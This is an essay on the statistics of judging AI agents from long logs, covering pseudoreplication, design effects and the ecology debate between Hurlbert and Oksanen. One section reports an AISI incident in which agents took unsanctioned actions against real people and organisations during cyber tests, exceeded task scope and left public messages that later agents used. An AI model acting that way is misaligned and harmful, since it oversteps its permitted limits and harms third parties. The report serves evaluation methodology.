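# Drawing conclusions from a few AI agents observed over a long time

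## What is being counted: agents, sessions and claims

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it act: it reads files, runs programs or sends messages, looks at the result and picks its next step. Some agents do this for weeks or months at a single job, and the log of their work can grow to thousands of pieces, all from one agent or a handful. An ecologist who takes a hundred water samples from one lake also has many observations of a single subject, as does a doctor who follows one patient through a year of treatment. How strongly such a record supports a conclusion depends on what the conclusion is about and on which things in the record count as separate pieces of evidence for it.

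In an invented example, an accounting firm runs three agents, Ash, Birch and Cedar, on the same model. Each keeps the books of a different client. From the logs, an auditor selects 400 sessions per agent in which the agent made a mistake, and scores each session 1 if the agent reported the mistake unprompted and 0 if it did not. Ash reported 336 of its mistakes (84%), Birch 300 (75%) and Cedar 264 (66%), for a total of 900 out of 1,200 (75%). A claim that the model reports three quarters of its mistakes would rest on only three agents, so citing 1,200 observations in support of it could mislead.

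### What belongs to an agent

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, the software that runs the loop, carries out tool calls and manages what the model sees at each step. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as A = (M, Σ, P), where M is the model, Σ is the persona, memories and standing rules that the operator supplies, and P is the form in which tasks arrive. A slightly wider definition works best for a long record, in which an agent is a model together with its instructions, tools, memory and surroundings, running as one continuing deployment. Any of these parts can change while the agent's name in the log stays the same.

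Changing an agent's model sometimes makes it a new agent, and the operator has to test to find out. Kang and colleagues gave three models the same persona and memory file, then put them through compliance dilemmas, most of which included some pressure to break the rules. Swapping one model for another changed the rate of compliant decisions by 3.3, 2.5 or 0.7 percentage points, depending on the pair. Restarting the same model changed it by less than one point, so the 0.7-point difference is indistinguishable from noise and the 2.5-point difference is only barely distinguishable. These results also call for caution because the 480 runs behind each rate are variations on twelve scenarios. Some agents use more than one model. In the survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), 59% of deployed agents coordinated several.

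Memory can matter much more. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model do the early tasks in a series, then gave its full history to another. A small model scored about 35 points higher with a larger model's shopping history than with its own. It also picked up habits, such as mentioning the budget and checking its work more often. The general pattern of gains and losses held when the researchers compared only histories with the same successes and failures, so the inherited text seems to work partly as an example of how to behave.

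Evidence is mixed on how much instructions change an agent's behavior. *EigenBench* (2025) crossed five models with five personas and attributed 79% of the variation in value-alignment scores to the persona and 21% to the model. That split partly reflects how different the persona prompts were, since they included a utilitarian and a Taoist. In one case studied by Wiedmann and colleagues, increasingly firm instructions to verify an answer raised the share of runs that checked against reference data only from 19% to 22%, while adding a tool that scored the current answer roughly tripled that share.

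Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went through several such changes in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for an hour. On April 16 it added a system prompt line limiting reply length, which later tests tied to a 3% drop on one evaluation. None of these changes required a new model, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the resulting complaints from normal variation. A few hundred sessions logged across those weeks could easily include several different agents recorded under one name.

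*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes the contrary view that an agent is whatever carries its identity, memory and code forward, so it survives a change of model or harness. That definition seems right for deciding who inherits an unfinished task, but pooling sessions requires a narrower one, because the old sessions must still predict the new ones. The working rule of Kang and colleagues fits this purpose. It treats the agent as the same after a change only if its behaviour has shifted no more than it does when the identical configuration restarts.

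### Levels of repetition

A session is one bounded stretch of an agent's activity that an observer scores as one data point. In Choi and colleagues' formal definition for agents that remember, the model ψ receives a task *xᵢ* and the accumulated history *hᵢ₋₁* in session *i*, and produces a sequence of reasoning, actions and observations, τᵢ = ψ(*hᵢ₋₁*, *xᵢ*). The task and this sequence then join the history for the next session. A run is one complete execution of an agent or a group of interacting agents from a given starting state. Each session is also a run if the agent starts every session from a blank state. Ash, Birch and Cedar carry their memory from one session to the next, so all 400 sessions belong to a single run.

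Sessions sit inside deployments, and deployments inside larger things:

| Level | What differs between two instances | Number in the invented record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | Random starting point, order of the data | 1 |
| Model version | Training data, method, later tuning | 1 |
| Deployment (agent) | Instructions, tools, memory, client | 3 |
| Session | Task, and the history so far | 1,200 |
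| Action | Step within the task | Tens of thousands |

The number in the bottom row can easily become large even when few agents are observed. InfoQ (2026) reports on Stella Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, or about 34 calls per session. At that rate, the invented record would contain about 41,000 actions, all by the same three agents.

People tend to forget the top row because a user of a commercial model normally sees the product of only one training run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting point and the order of the data. Scores varied between runs, and the variance from training was about twice the sampling variance that evaluations usually report. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts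 Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also varied only the seed, training five copies per model and dataset, and found that harmfulness scores differed between copies, in some cases substantially. The problem may be smaller in larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds become more similar again late in training, while smaller ones never do. But the study measured agreement in predicting the next word, which is quite different from how an agent behaves over a month of bookkeeping.

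Real records often have levels that the table leaves out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of what coding agents leave out of their own reports, used sessions grouped by code repository. Between 8% and 16% of the variation in its main measures was between repositories, so two sessions from the same repository were, on average, more alike than two picked at random.

### Frequencies and dispositions

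Ash's 84% is a frequency, but people usually want to know about a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis: a thing is disposed to do M in condition C when it would do M if C held. A glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile, so a disposition can exist without a single observed instance. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, called this analysis "Simple indeed – but false", because something else can interfere when the condition arises. A standard example is a fragile glass in good packing material, which would not break if struck. An agent can also show a behaviour without having the disposition. If Birch's client has a form with a compulsory field for errors, Birch may fill it in without any general tendency to admit mistakes.

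A later proposal, by Manley and Wasserman, suits agents better because an agent's behaviour varies even from the same starting point. On their account, a thing has the disposition if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. The standing objection is that nobody has explained how to weigh the cases against one another, which is a practical difficulty with agents. Suppose all three agents report 90% of the mistakes a client would notice and 50% of the hidden ones. Ash made 340 noticeable and 60 hidden mistakes, so it would report 306 + 30 = 336. Birch made 250 and 150, so it would report 225 + 75 = 300. Cedar made 160 and 240, so it would report 144 + 120 = 264. Three agents with identical dispositions could therefore have produced exactly the totals in the record. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about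 evaluations that reduce a tendency to one score, because the score depends on the mix of situations in the test.

One frequency can also fit two different dispositions. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that seldom interferes with its own shutdown. The model may have little tendency towards self-preservation, or little tendency to interfere with any procedure that humans have set up. Shutdown tests might not separate these dispositions, but the two would lead to different behaviour if a threat to the model no longer looked like a shutdown. Similarly, Ash may tend to disclose errors, or it may tend to write long closing summaries in which errors happen to appear. Only sessions without a summary would tell these apart.

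### Three claims, three units

The auditor's scores could go into three quite different sentences:

- Ash, working for this client with this prompt and memory, reports about 84% of its mistakes.
- The same model, in other firms' deployments, would report about 75% of its mistakes.
- Bookkeeping agents, whoever trained the model, report about 75% of their mistakes.

A unit is the thing that must be repeated independently for a given claim to gain support. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding whether an agent is fit for deployment, requires the unit to match whatever the claim generalises to. Rerunning an agent on one case does not create a new case, and cases from the same customer or site have to stay together in the analysis. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of testing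 whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. A researcher could weigh five brains of each sex once, or one brain of each sex five times. Both designs give ten numbers, but the second includes only one mouse of each sex, so it cannot show whether males have heavier brains in general.

The unit for the claim about Ash is the session, and there are 400. For the claim about the model in other deployments, the unit is the deployment, and there are three. For the claim about bookkeeping agents in general, the unit has to be at least the model, and the record contains only one. Adding models would help with that last claim only if someone could say how they were chosen. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) makes this point about agent benchmarks, whose results describe the named agents exactly but don't support firm conclusions about future agents without a defined population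 and a way of sampling from it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing any extension to a new context, model or version as uncertain until someone replicates the result or analyses whether it carries over.

### Independence, standard error and confidence interval

Two observations are independent if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other once you know the overall rate. Shared causes can make observations dependent. Lazic and colleagues mention animals that drink from one water bottle, where a wrong dose affects the whole cage. An edit to Cedar's prompt also affects every later Cedar session, and an update to the model affects all three agents at once. Observations can also be dependent because one directly influences another. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) argues that when one run changes another through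 saved files or records, the number of rows is no longer the number of separate attempts. The analysis then has to model the dependence or treat the whole connected set as the unit. The effect of dependence varies in size. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked 19 combinations of agent and test condition for clustered failures and found so little clustering that the worst case would have widened its margins of error by only 7%.

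The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically be from the true value if someone repeatedly collected the same amount of data. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent observations, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Ash, that gives √(0.84 × 0.16/400), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 80% to 88%. In the long run, 95% of intervals made this way contain the true value.

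The same formula applied to all 1,200 sessions gives a standard error of 1.25 points and an interval from 72.5% to 77.5%. This interval is far too narrow to describe the model in other deployments, because the formula treats each session as though it came from a separate deployment, when all 1,200 came from three. Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the same error with repeated answers to one prompt, where counting every answer separately shrinks the standard error by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of repeats.

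If each deployment counts as one observation, the data are three rates, 84%, 75% and 66%. Their standard deviation is 9 points, and dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 5.2. Because three numbers give an unreliable estimate of the spread, the usual multiplier of about 2 rises to 4.3, and the interval runs from 53% to 97%. This interval assumes that the three clients resemble a random draw from all the places where the model might work, and that rates across those places roughly follow a bell curve. No interval can be calculated for bookkeeping agents in general, because the variation between models can't be estimated from one model.

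If the auditor continues until each agent has 4,000 scored sessions and the three rates stay the same, Ash's interval shrinks to about one percentage point on either side, which is useful to anyone who employs Ash. The interval for the model in other deployments still runs from 53% to 97%, because it is calculated only from the three rates. The additional sessions all come from the same three clients, sets of instructions and memories. If a line in Cedar's instructions makes it less likely to report mistakes, the line still has that effect in session 4,000, and more sessions with Cedar cannot show how many other deployments have a similar line.

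## Counting repeated measurements as independent: the dispute in ecology

The word pseudoreplication comes from ecology, where researchers argued about it for decades. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, reviewed 176 field experiments, most of them from the late 1970s, and found the error in 48, or 27%. Only 101 of the experiments could have contained it, because the other 75 used no inferential statistics, the methods for drawing conclusions beyond the data in hand. The error appeared in 48% of those 101, including 62% of the studies of life on the sea floor, 57% of the studies of small mammals, and 26% of the studies of freshwater plankton, where experiments are easiest to set up.

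In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves in a lake rot faster at a depth of one metre or ten, and sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. If the two sets of bags differ, a statistical test can show that the two spots differ, but not that the difference is due to depth, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

### Simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication

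Simple pseudoreplication occurs when each treatment has only one unit and the researcher counts several samples from it as several units. Hurlbert imagines a herbicide that does nothing to beetles. A researcher divides a field in half, sprays one half and counts the beetles in square-metre samples from each. Before the spraying, the halves already averaged 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. The researcher then runs a significance test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the herbicide had no effect. By convention, a probability (or p-value) below 0.05 counts as significant, so a sound test of a harmless herbicide should give a false positive 5% of the time. In the divided field, the false-positive rate is 6% with three samples per half, 16% with 30, 42% with 100 and 88% with 300. The rate rises because more samples make the test better at detecting a difference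 that the herbicide did not cause. If the researcher instead marks out many small plots and randomly chooses which to spray, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

Two of the agents in the invented accounting firm resemble the two halves of the field. Suppose the auditor adds a useless line to Ash's instructions, leaves Birch's alone and compares how often each reports its mistakes. With 40 sessions each, rates of 84% and 75% give a p-value of about 0.3. With 400 each, the same rates give 0.002, even if the whole gap comes from differences in the mistakes that the two clients' books produce. Comparing the agents before the change would not solve this problem. Researchers often report that their two units showed no significant difference beforehand, but Hurlbert points out that this only reflects how few samples they took, because any two fields differ. Any two deployments probably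 differ too.

Even Ronald Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, made this mistake. In 1923 he tested the effect of manure on potatoes in a field with manure on one half and none on the other.

Temporal pseudoreplication means treating samples taken from one unit on different dates as if they came from separate units. For example, an ecologist might fertilise one lake, leave another alone, measure the algae in both every week for 20 weeks and enter 20 values per treatment in a statistical test. A disease that kills the algae-eating animals in one lake would affect many weekly measurements in a row. A company makes the same mistake if it gives one agent a new memory tool, gives another agent none and treats 20 weekly error-reporting rates from each as independent results. If the first agent saves a note in week 3 that small errors are not worth mentioning, the note can lower its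 reporting rate in every later week. Hurlbert does not object to measuring a unit repeatedly, which gives a better picture of that unit.

Hurlbert's remedy is to apply each treatment to several units and to mix the treatments together in space and time. This protects against chance events during the experiment, such as someone leaving an open bottle of formaldehyde at one end of a laboratory bench. The Claude Code bug of March 26, 2026 was such an event. Anyone who compared an old instruction before that date with a new one after it would have measured the effect of the bug along with the effect of the new instruction.

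Sacrificial pseudoreplication can happen even in an experiment with several units per treatment. The researcher has information about how much those units differ from one another, but throws it away by pooling their data. In Hurlbert's invented example, an ecologist wants to know whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, fences foxes out of two plots and leaves two open. A month later, the traps contain these animals:

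| Plot | Males | Females | Share male |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fenced 1 | 22 | 13 | 63% |
| Fenced 2 | 9 | 7 | 56% |
| Open 1 | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Open 2 | 97 | 130 | 43% |

Pooling the voles gives 31 males out of 51 (61%) in the fenced plots and 112 out of 252 (44%) in the open ones. This difference is significant on a chi-square test, which compares counts in categories. But the result comes almost entirely from the second open plot, which is unlike the other three and supplied most of the voles. If each plot counts once, the averages are 59.5% and 51.5%. A t-test, which compares averages, then gives a value of about 0.9, below the 4.3 needed for significance with four plots.

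Agents' logs can differ greatly in length, which makes pooling especially tempting. Suppose an operator gives two of four agents a new instruction and pools the sessions in each group. If one agent without the instruction handles ten times as many sessions as the other, the pooled rate for that group mostly reflects the busier agent's rate.

### Whether ecologists stopped doing it

Twelve years later, Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996), in *Pseudoreplication Revisited*, reviewed 892 articles from the main journals that Hurlbert had used, most of them published in 1992. They found 119 field experiments that used inferential statistics, and 14 of these (12%) contained the error. Another three papers were hard to classify because their authors admitted that they had not replicated the treatment, yet still centred their titles and discussions on its statistically significant effects. Counting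 these raises the figure to 14%. Most cases were simple pseudoreplication, and none were sacrificial.

Ecologists had probably learned something, since many of the papers cited Hurlbert. But the fall from 48% to 12% may overstate the improvement. Heffner and colleagues first put the rate at 29%, and lowered it to 12% only after writing to the papers' authors, who explained designs that the papers had described badly. Some papers had left out the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind a test. Hurlbert mentions no such correspondence in his account of the 1984 survey, so 29% may be the fairer figure to compare with 48%. Readers of an agent study can have the same problem if the paper gives the total number of sessions but not how many agents produced them.

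### Experiments too large to repeat

In *Logic of experiments in ecology*, Oksanen (2001) argued that the demand for replication had itself done harm, because researchers were shrinking their experiments in order to repeat them, sometimes to a size at which competing theories predict the same result. One group had tested the effects of extra food and fewer predators on rodents in enclosures. Both raised rodent numbers in the short term, as nearly every theory would have predicted. In such a case, Oksanen wrote, "no amount of technical impeccability can make the work instructive". Anyone who studies long-running agents faces a similar choice. One-hour tests of fresh agents are easy to repeat a hundred times, but they can't show what an agent does after accumulating memory for three months.

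Oksanen's positive argument starts from the form of a scientific prediction. A theory that predicts what happens to all lakes of a certain kind also predicts what happens to any one of them, so a single treated lake and a single untreated one can test it. This works only if the predicted change is much larger than the ordinary variation between lakes. Oksanen expresses the remaining doubt as a formula:

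*p*₀ = *p*ᵥ + *p*ₗ − *p*ᵥ*p*ₗ

Here *p*₀ is the probability of seeing the observed difference without any true treatment effect. It combines *p*ᵥ, the probability that sampling error and variation within each site produced the difference, with *p*ₗ, the probability that some local factor other than the treatment did. Statistical methods can estimate *p*ᵥ, but *p*ₗ has to come from knowledge of the system.

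The formula also shows why a long log is of limited help. Suppose Cedar reports far more of its mistakes after a change to its instructions, and thousands of sessions have brought *p*ᵥ down to 0.001. If the auditor thinks there is a one in five chance that the client's new accounting software caused the increase, *p*₀ is about 0.201. More sessions can remove only the 0.001. To lower the rest, the auditor has to find out what the software did, or make the same change to agents whose clients did not change software.

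Hurlbert had accepted much of this in 1984. He wrote that a single unit per treatment was "neither surprising nor bad" when the unit was a whole lake or watershed, and praised two famous examples, the deforestation of a watershed at Hubbard Brook and the fertilisation of whole lakes in Canada. Neither project replicated its treatments, but he thought both demonstrated their effects convincingly with almost no inferential statistics. He objected to significance tests that made such results look more rigorous than they were. Oksanen thought it rude to leave the statistics out, because readers need to know how well the samples represent each lake.

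In 2004 the two exchanged replies. In *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, Hurlbert insisted that pseudoreplication is an error of analysis and interpretation, so a lack of replication alone does not make an experiment an example of it. He also admitted that the abstract of his 1984 article had defined the error too broadly. The definition covered every test for treatment effects without replicated treatments, and some of those tests are valid.

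One valid design gives each unit a different amount of the same treatment. If six fields receive six doses of fertiliser, a researcher can fit a straight line to the six yields and use the scatter around it to judge whether the slope is more than chance. The other design combines two or more treatments and gives each combination to one unit. Three kinds of memory and three sets of instructions would need nine agents. The researcher subtracts the average effect of each memory and each set of instructions, then uses the remaining variation to measure chance. If the true relationship is curved, or if the treatments affect each other, the remaining variation is too large, and the test becomes more likely to miss a real effect than to show a false one. Both designs are useful when a researcher can run only one agent per condition, but they still need six or nine agents, so they don't help with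 a record of one agent.

Hurlbert's sharper criticism of tests on just two units was that two units always differ somehow. Enough measurements will therefore nearly always produce a significant difference, and half the time it will lie in the predicted direction by chance. Oksanen, in *The devil lies in details*, answered that a good prediction specifies more than a direction. His group had studied voles on islands in a large lake, where mammalian predators couldn't reach them. The theory predicted far more voles than on the mainland and winter grazing heavy enough to destroy the woody plants, and the group found both. Oksanen also imagined Galileo dropping a heavy ball and a light one from the tower of Pisa a hundred times. Air resistance would have given the heavy ball a statistically significant lead, and a reader who looked only at significance would have taken this as support for Aristotle's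 theory that heavier objects fall faster.

Oksanen seems right that a large and specific change can be convincing in a single case, though Hurlbert also seems right that the p-value isn't what makes it convincing. Few predictions about agents are that strong. A change of client could easily produce a gap between 84% and 75%. But if Ash's rate fell from 84% to 5% on the day someone deleted an instruction, and nothing else changed that day, few people would ask for a second agent before blaming the deletion. They would still need to observe other agents to learn whether the instruction matters as much for them.

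By the end, Oksanen and Hurlbert disagreed less than their tone suggests. Oksanen agreed that the label "pseudoreplication" is fair when someone presents a difference between two units as a statistically demonstrated treatment effect. He proposed calling studies that make no such claim "experimental events". He had already advised ecologists to replicate whenever feasible, and had accepted that reasoning from particular cases to a general rule requires replication. This requirement also applies to an unexpected finding from an experiment that began as a test of a firm prediction. Hurlbert opposed rejecting experiments automatically because they lacked replication.

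Oksanen and Hurlbert continued to disagree about how to spend research money. Oksanen favoured many single experiments in different places, with a later meta-analysis (a statistical combination of separate studies) to provide the replication. Hurlbert doubted that combining many noisy estimates would yield much. Oksanen's approach may work better for agents than for lakes, because many companies already run agents on the same model. But if companies publish their logs only when they have something remarkable to report, the combined result will be biased.

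### Modelling the dependence

In *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* (2009), Schank and Koehnle attacked the concept itself. They granted that it had at first drawn attention to important concerns about how ecologists designed and analysed experiments. But they argued that its core ideas rest on misunderstandings of statistical independence, control groups and the contexts in which people draw statistical inferences. They also argued that other fields handle the same difficulties with more advanced statistics. In their view, there is no universal criterion for deciding which experiments to accept.

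*Pseudoreplication capstone* (Hurlbert, 2010) lists corrections to a follow-up article by the same pair. They had written that measurements of fish in a shared pond are independent, because measuring one fish gives no information about the size of the next. Hurlbert replied that nobody can judge independence without first stating the hypothesis. If the question is whether fish in two ponds differ in size, a random sample of fish from each pond is enough. If the question is whether a new feed makes fish grow, and only one pond receives it, the same measurements are not independent, because everything else about that pond also affects all of its fish. Likewise, Ash's 400 sessions may be good evidence that Ash and Birch differ, but very weak evidence about why.

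There is less disagreement about statistical models than the papers' titles suggest. A multilevel model estimates the variation between units separately from the variation within them, and Hurlbert calls such models a valuable tool. He adds that in a simple experiment, averaging the samples from each unit first gives the same test result for a treatment effect as fitting a nested model to all the samples. But a model cannot measure ordinary variation between agents when each treatment has only one agent. The researcher then has to estimate that variation from another source, such as a design with graded doses or earlier studies of similar agents.

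Schank and Koehnle have a stronger case when they object to the view that any shared environment invalidates a study. How much observations depend on one another is an empirical question, and sometimes the dependence is very small, as in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. An auditor who always reduced each agent to a single number might lose useful information about how its behaviour varies with the task. The auditor can avoid this by measuring the dependence, which again requires several agents.

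### Nineteen actions in ten runs

All of this applies to the counts in *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

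Reporting that 19 actions occurred requires no statistics, but the figure is a poor basis for estimating a rate because the actions came in clusters. AISI says that they were not separate incidents and that most arose from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

The run is the natural unit for the claim that Mythos 5 acts this way at a certain rate on these two ranges, under these conditions. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) contained unsanctioned actions. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points and the 95% interval would be 9% to 33%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run out of 35 (3%). Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between the two models.

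But the runs were not all independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Heffner and colleagues describe a similar problem in an imagined experiment. Twenty female rodents live in separate cages, and half of them eat a plant compound that might bring on the breeding season. Females in heat give off airborne signals that can bring others into heat, so animals in the same room do not respond independently, and their cages can't be counted as separate units.

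The effect on the AISI figures could be large. Suppose four of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went out of bounds did so only because of what an earlier agent had left behind. Without that influence, the comparison would be 5 of 43 against 1 of 35, and the p-value would rise to about 0.2. The true number might be lower or higher, and we can't determine it from the summary counts alone.

A number of the runs also shared a cause, a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, although some runs went out of bounds even with the necessary instructions. The 21% therefore averages over at least two situations, and it might have been different with another share of faulty prompts.

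A claim about how Mythos 5 behaves on security challenges in general would rest on two challenges. These counts don't support any claim about its behaviour in ordinary use, because every run took place in a test with unusual permissions, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. A claim about advanced models in general would rest on at most seven models, which AISI did not choose at random. Five of the seven took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that took unsanctioned actions in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 13% chance of taking none in nine independent runs.

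A single run can be enough to support one conclusion. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The claim that they never need it covers all such models, and Oksanen thought a single case could test a claim of that kind. One confirmed run in which agents without the instruction fail to leave real people alone is enough to refute it.

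## How much many sessions from few agents are worth

As evidence of how the model behaves in other deployments, the accounting firm's 1,200 sessions are worth far fewer than 1,200 independent observations, though usually more than three. A short calculation gives the number.

### The variance of an average over agents

Suppose the score of each session is a sum of three parts:

score = μ + *a* + *e*

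Here μ is the average rate over all the deployments where the model might work, *a* is the agent's lasting difference from that average, and *e* is the session's difference from the agent's usual behaviour. Let *B* be the variance of *a* between agents and *W* the variance of *e* within an agent. When scores are 0 or 1, an agent with rate *p* has a within-agent variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over agents.

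Averaging *m* sessions from one agent divides the variance of *e* by *m*, but it does nothing to *a*, which is the same in every session. The agent's average therefore has a variance of *B* + *W*/*m*. Averaging over *k* independent agents divides the whole sum by *k*:

variance of the mean = *B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*)

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same expression for benchmarks, with tasks in place of agents and repeated attempts in place of sessions. More sessions shrink only the second term. The derivation assumes that an agent's sessions are independent once its rate is fixed. If each session resembles the one before, extra sessions are worth even less.

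The intraclass correlation, ρ = *B*/(*B* + *W*), is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between agents. It is also the correlation between two sessions of the same agent. Writing *V* for the total variance, and putting *B* = ρ*V* and *W* = (1 − ρ)*V* into the formula, gives

variance of the mean = *V*/(*km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that *km* independent sessions would have. The second, the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is because the sessions come in groups. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, *km*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches *k*/ρ but never exceeds it.

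Suppose ρ is 0.2 for the firm's agents. With 400 sessions each, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.2 = 80.8, so the 1,200 sessions are worth 1,200/80.8, or about 15 independent ones. The ceiling is 3/0.2 = 15, so logging 4,000 sessions per agent would add almost nothing. Ten sessions per agent would have been worth about 11 independent ones.

The ρ of 0.2 is an assumption, somewhat above the 8% to 16% of variation that the study of coding agents' reports found between repositories. It implies that agents' true rates have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. The standard deviation among Ash, Birch and Cedar is 9 points, which implies a ρ of about 0.04 and an effective sample size of about 70. But an estimate of spread from three agents is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 5 points to 57, past the maximum of 43 that is possible for rates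 averaging 75%. So the auditor can't rule out a ρ of 0.2, and would need data from other deployments to choose between effective sample sizes of 15 and 70.

Even a tiny correlation matters when each agent has a long log. With ρ = 0.01, the design effect is about 5 for 400 sessions per agent and about 41 for 4,000. Economists call the design effect the Moulton factor. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that ignoring correlation within large groups can cause large errors even when the correlations are very small.

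### When the claim covers only these agents

If the firm's owner asks only how often Ash, Birch and Cedar report their mistakes, the between-agent term drops out, because these agents' departures from the model's average are part of what the owner wants to know rather than sampling error. The remaining term, *W*/(*km*), gives a standard error of 1.2 points here, and enough sessions can make that error as small as the owner likes.

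The 1.25 points from treating all 1,200 sessions as independent is therefore nearly right for this question, though with a larger ρ it would be wrong here too. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompts. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74, because a model usually passed a given problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. A 95% interval that pooled the runs was about half the correct width for performance on new problems and about twice the correct width for performance on those 99. After the researchers corrected the intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate.

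Zhou and colleagues also calculated that running each problem an unlimited number of times, instead of once, would have narrowed the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Their temperature setting, which controls how much a model's output varies, was fairly low, and a higher one would probably leave more variation for repetition to average out.

### Measured design effects

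Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured design effects in seven collections of agent trajectories, the records of an agent's attempts at a task. The effects ranged from 1.0 to 17.6. Four of the collections show what drives them:

| Collection | Trajectories | Tasks | ρ | Design effect | Independent trajectories they are worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
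| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 17.6 | 30 |
| Simple web tasks, weak agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 13.0 | 39 |
| Tool-use dialogues | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 257 |
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 459 |

The code-repair collection has a higher ρ than the terminal sessions but a much lower design effect, because it has only two or three attempts per task rather than 40.

The groups in these collections are tasks, each attempted many times by one or more agents, whereas the groups in the accounting firm are agents, each with many tasks. The arithmetic is the same, but the values of ρ don't carry over. Nearly every agent may fail a difficult terminal task, while two bookkeeping deployments of one model might behave quite similarly. The auditor needs ρ between long-running deployments of one model, which none of these studies measured.

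Scoring the sessions can also introduce repetition. Suppose the auditor asks a language model ten times whether Ash reported a particular mistake. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, with ten ratings per item. In the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. However many times a model rates a single item, its ratings can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, and in that half of the benchmark 1/ρ was at most 2.

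For anyone generalising to new queries or new agents, a high intraclass correlation means that the repetitions were largely redundant. Some evaluators see a high value as good, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting it alongside accuracy, because an agent that gives consistent results on each query will have a high one. That's reasonable for measuring consistency, but the value can also rise merely because someone chose a more varied set of queries.

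### More agents or more sessions

If starting another agent costs *c*ₐ and scoring another session costs *c*ₛ, the most precise design for a given budget has √(*Wc*ₐ/*Bc*ₛ) sessions per agent. Zhou and colleagues give this formula for runs per problem. With ρ = 0.2, *W*/*B* is 4. If a new agent costs as much as 100 scored sessions, the best number is √400 = 20 sessions per agent. For slightly less than the cost of three agents with 400 sessions each, the firm could have had 12 agents with 20 each. Those 240 sessions would be worth 50 independent ones, compared with 15 for the 1,200 sessions from three agents.

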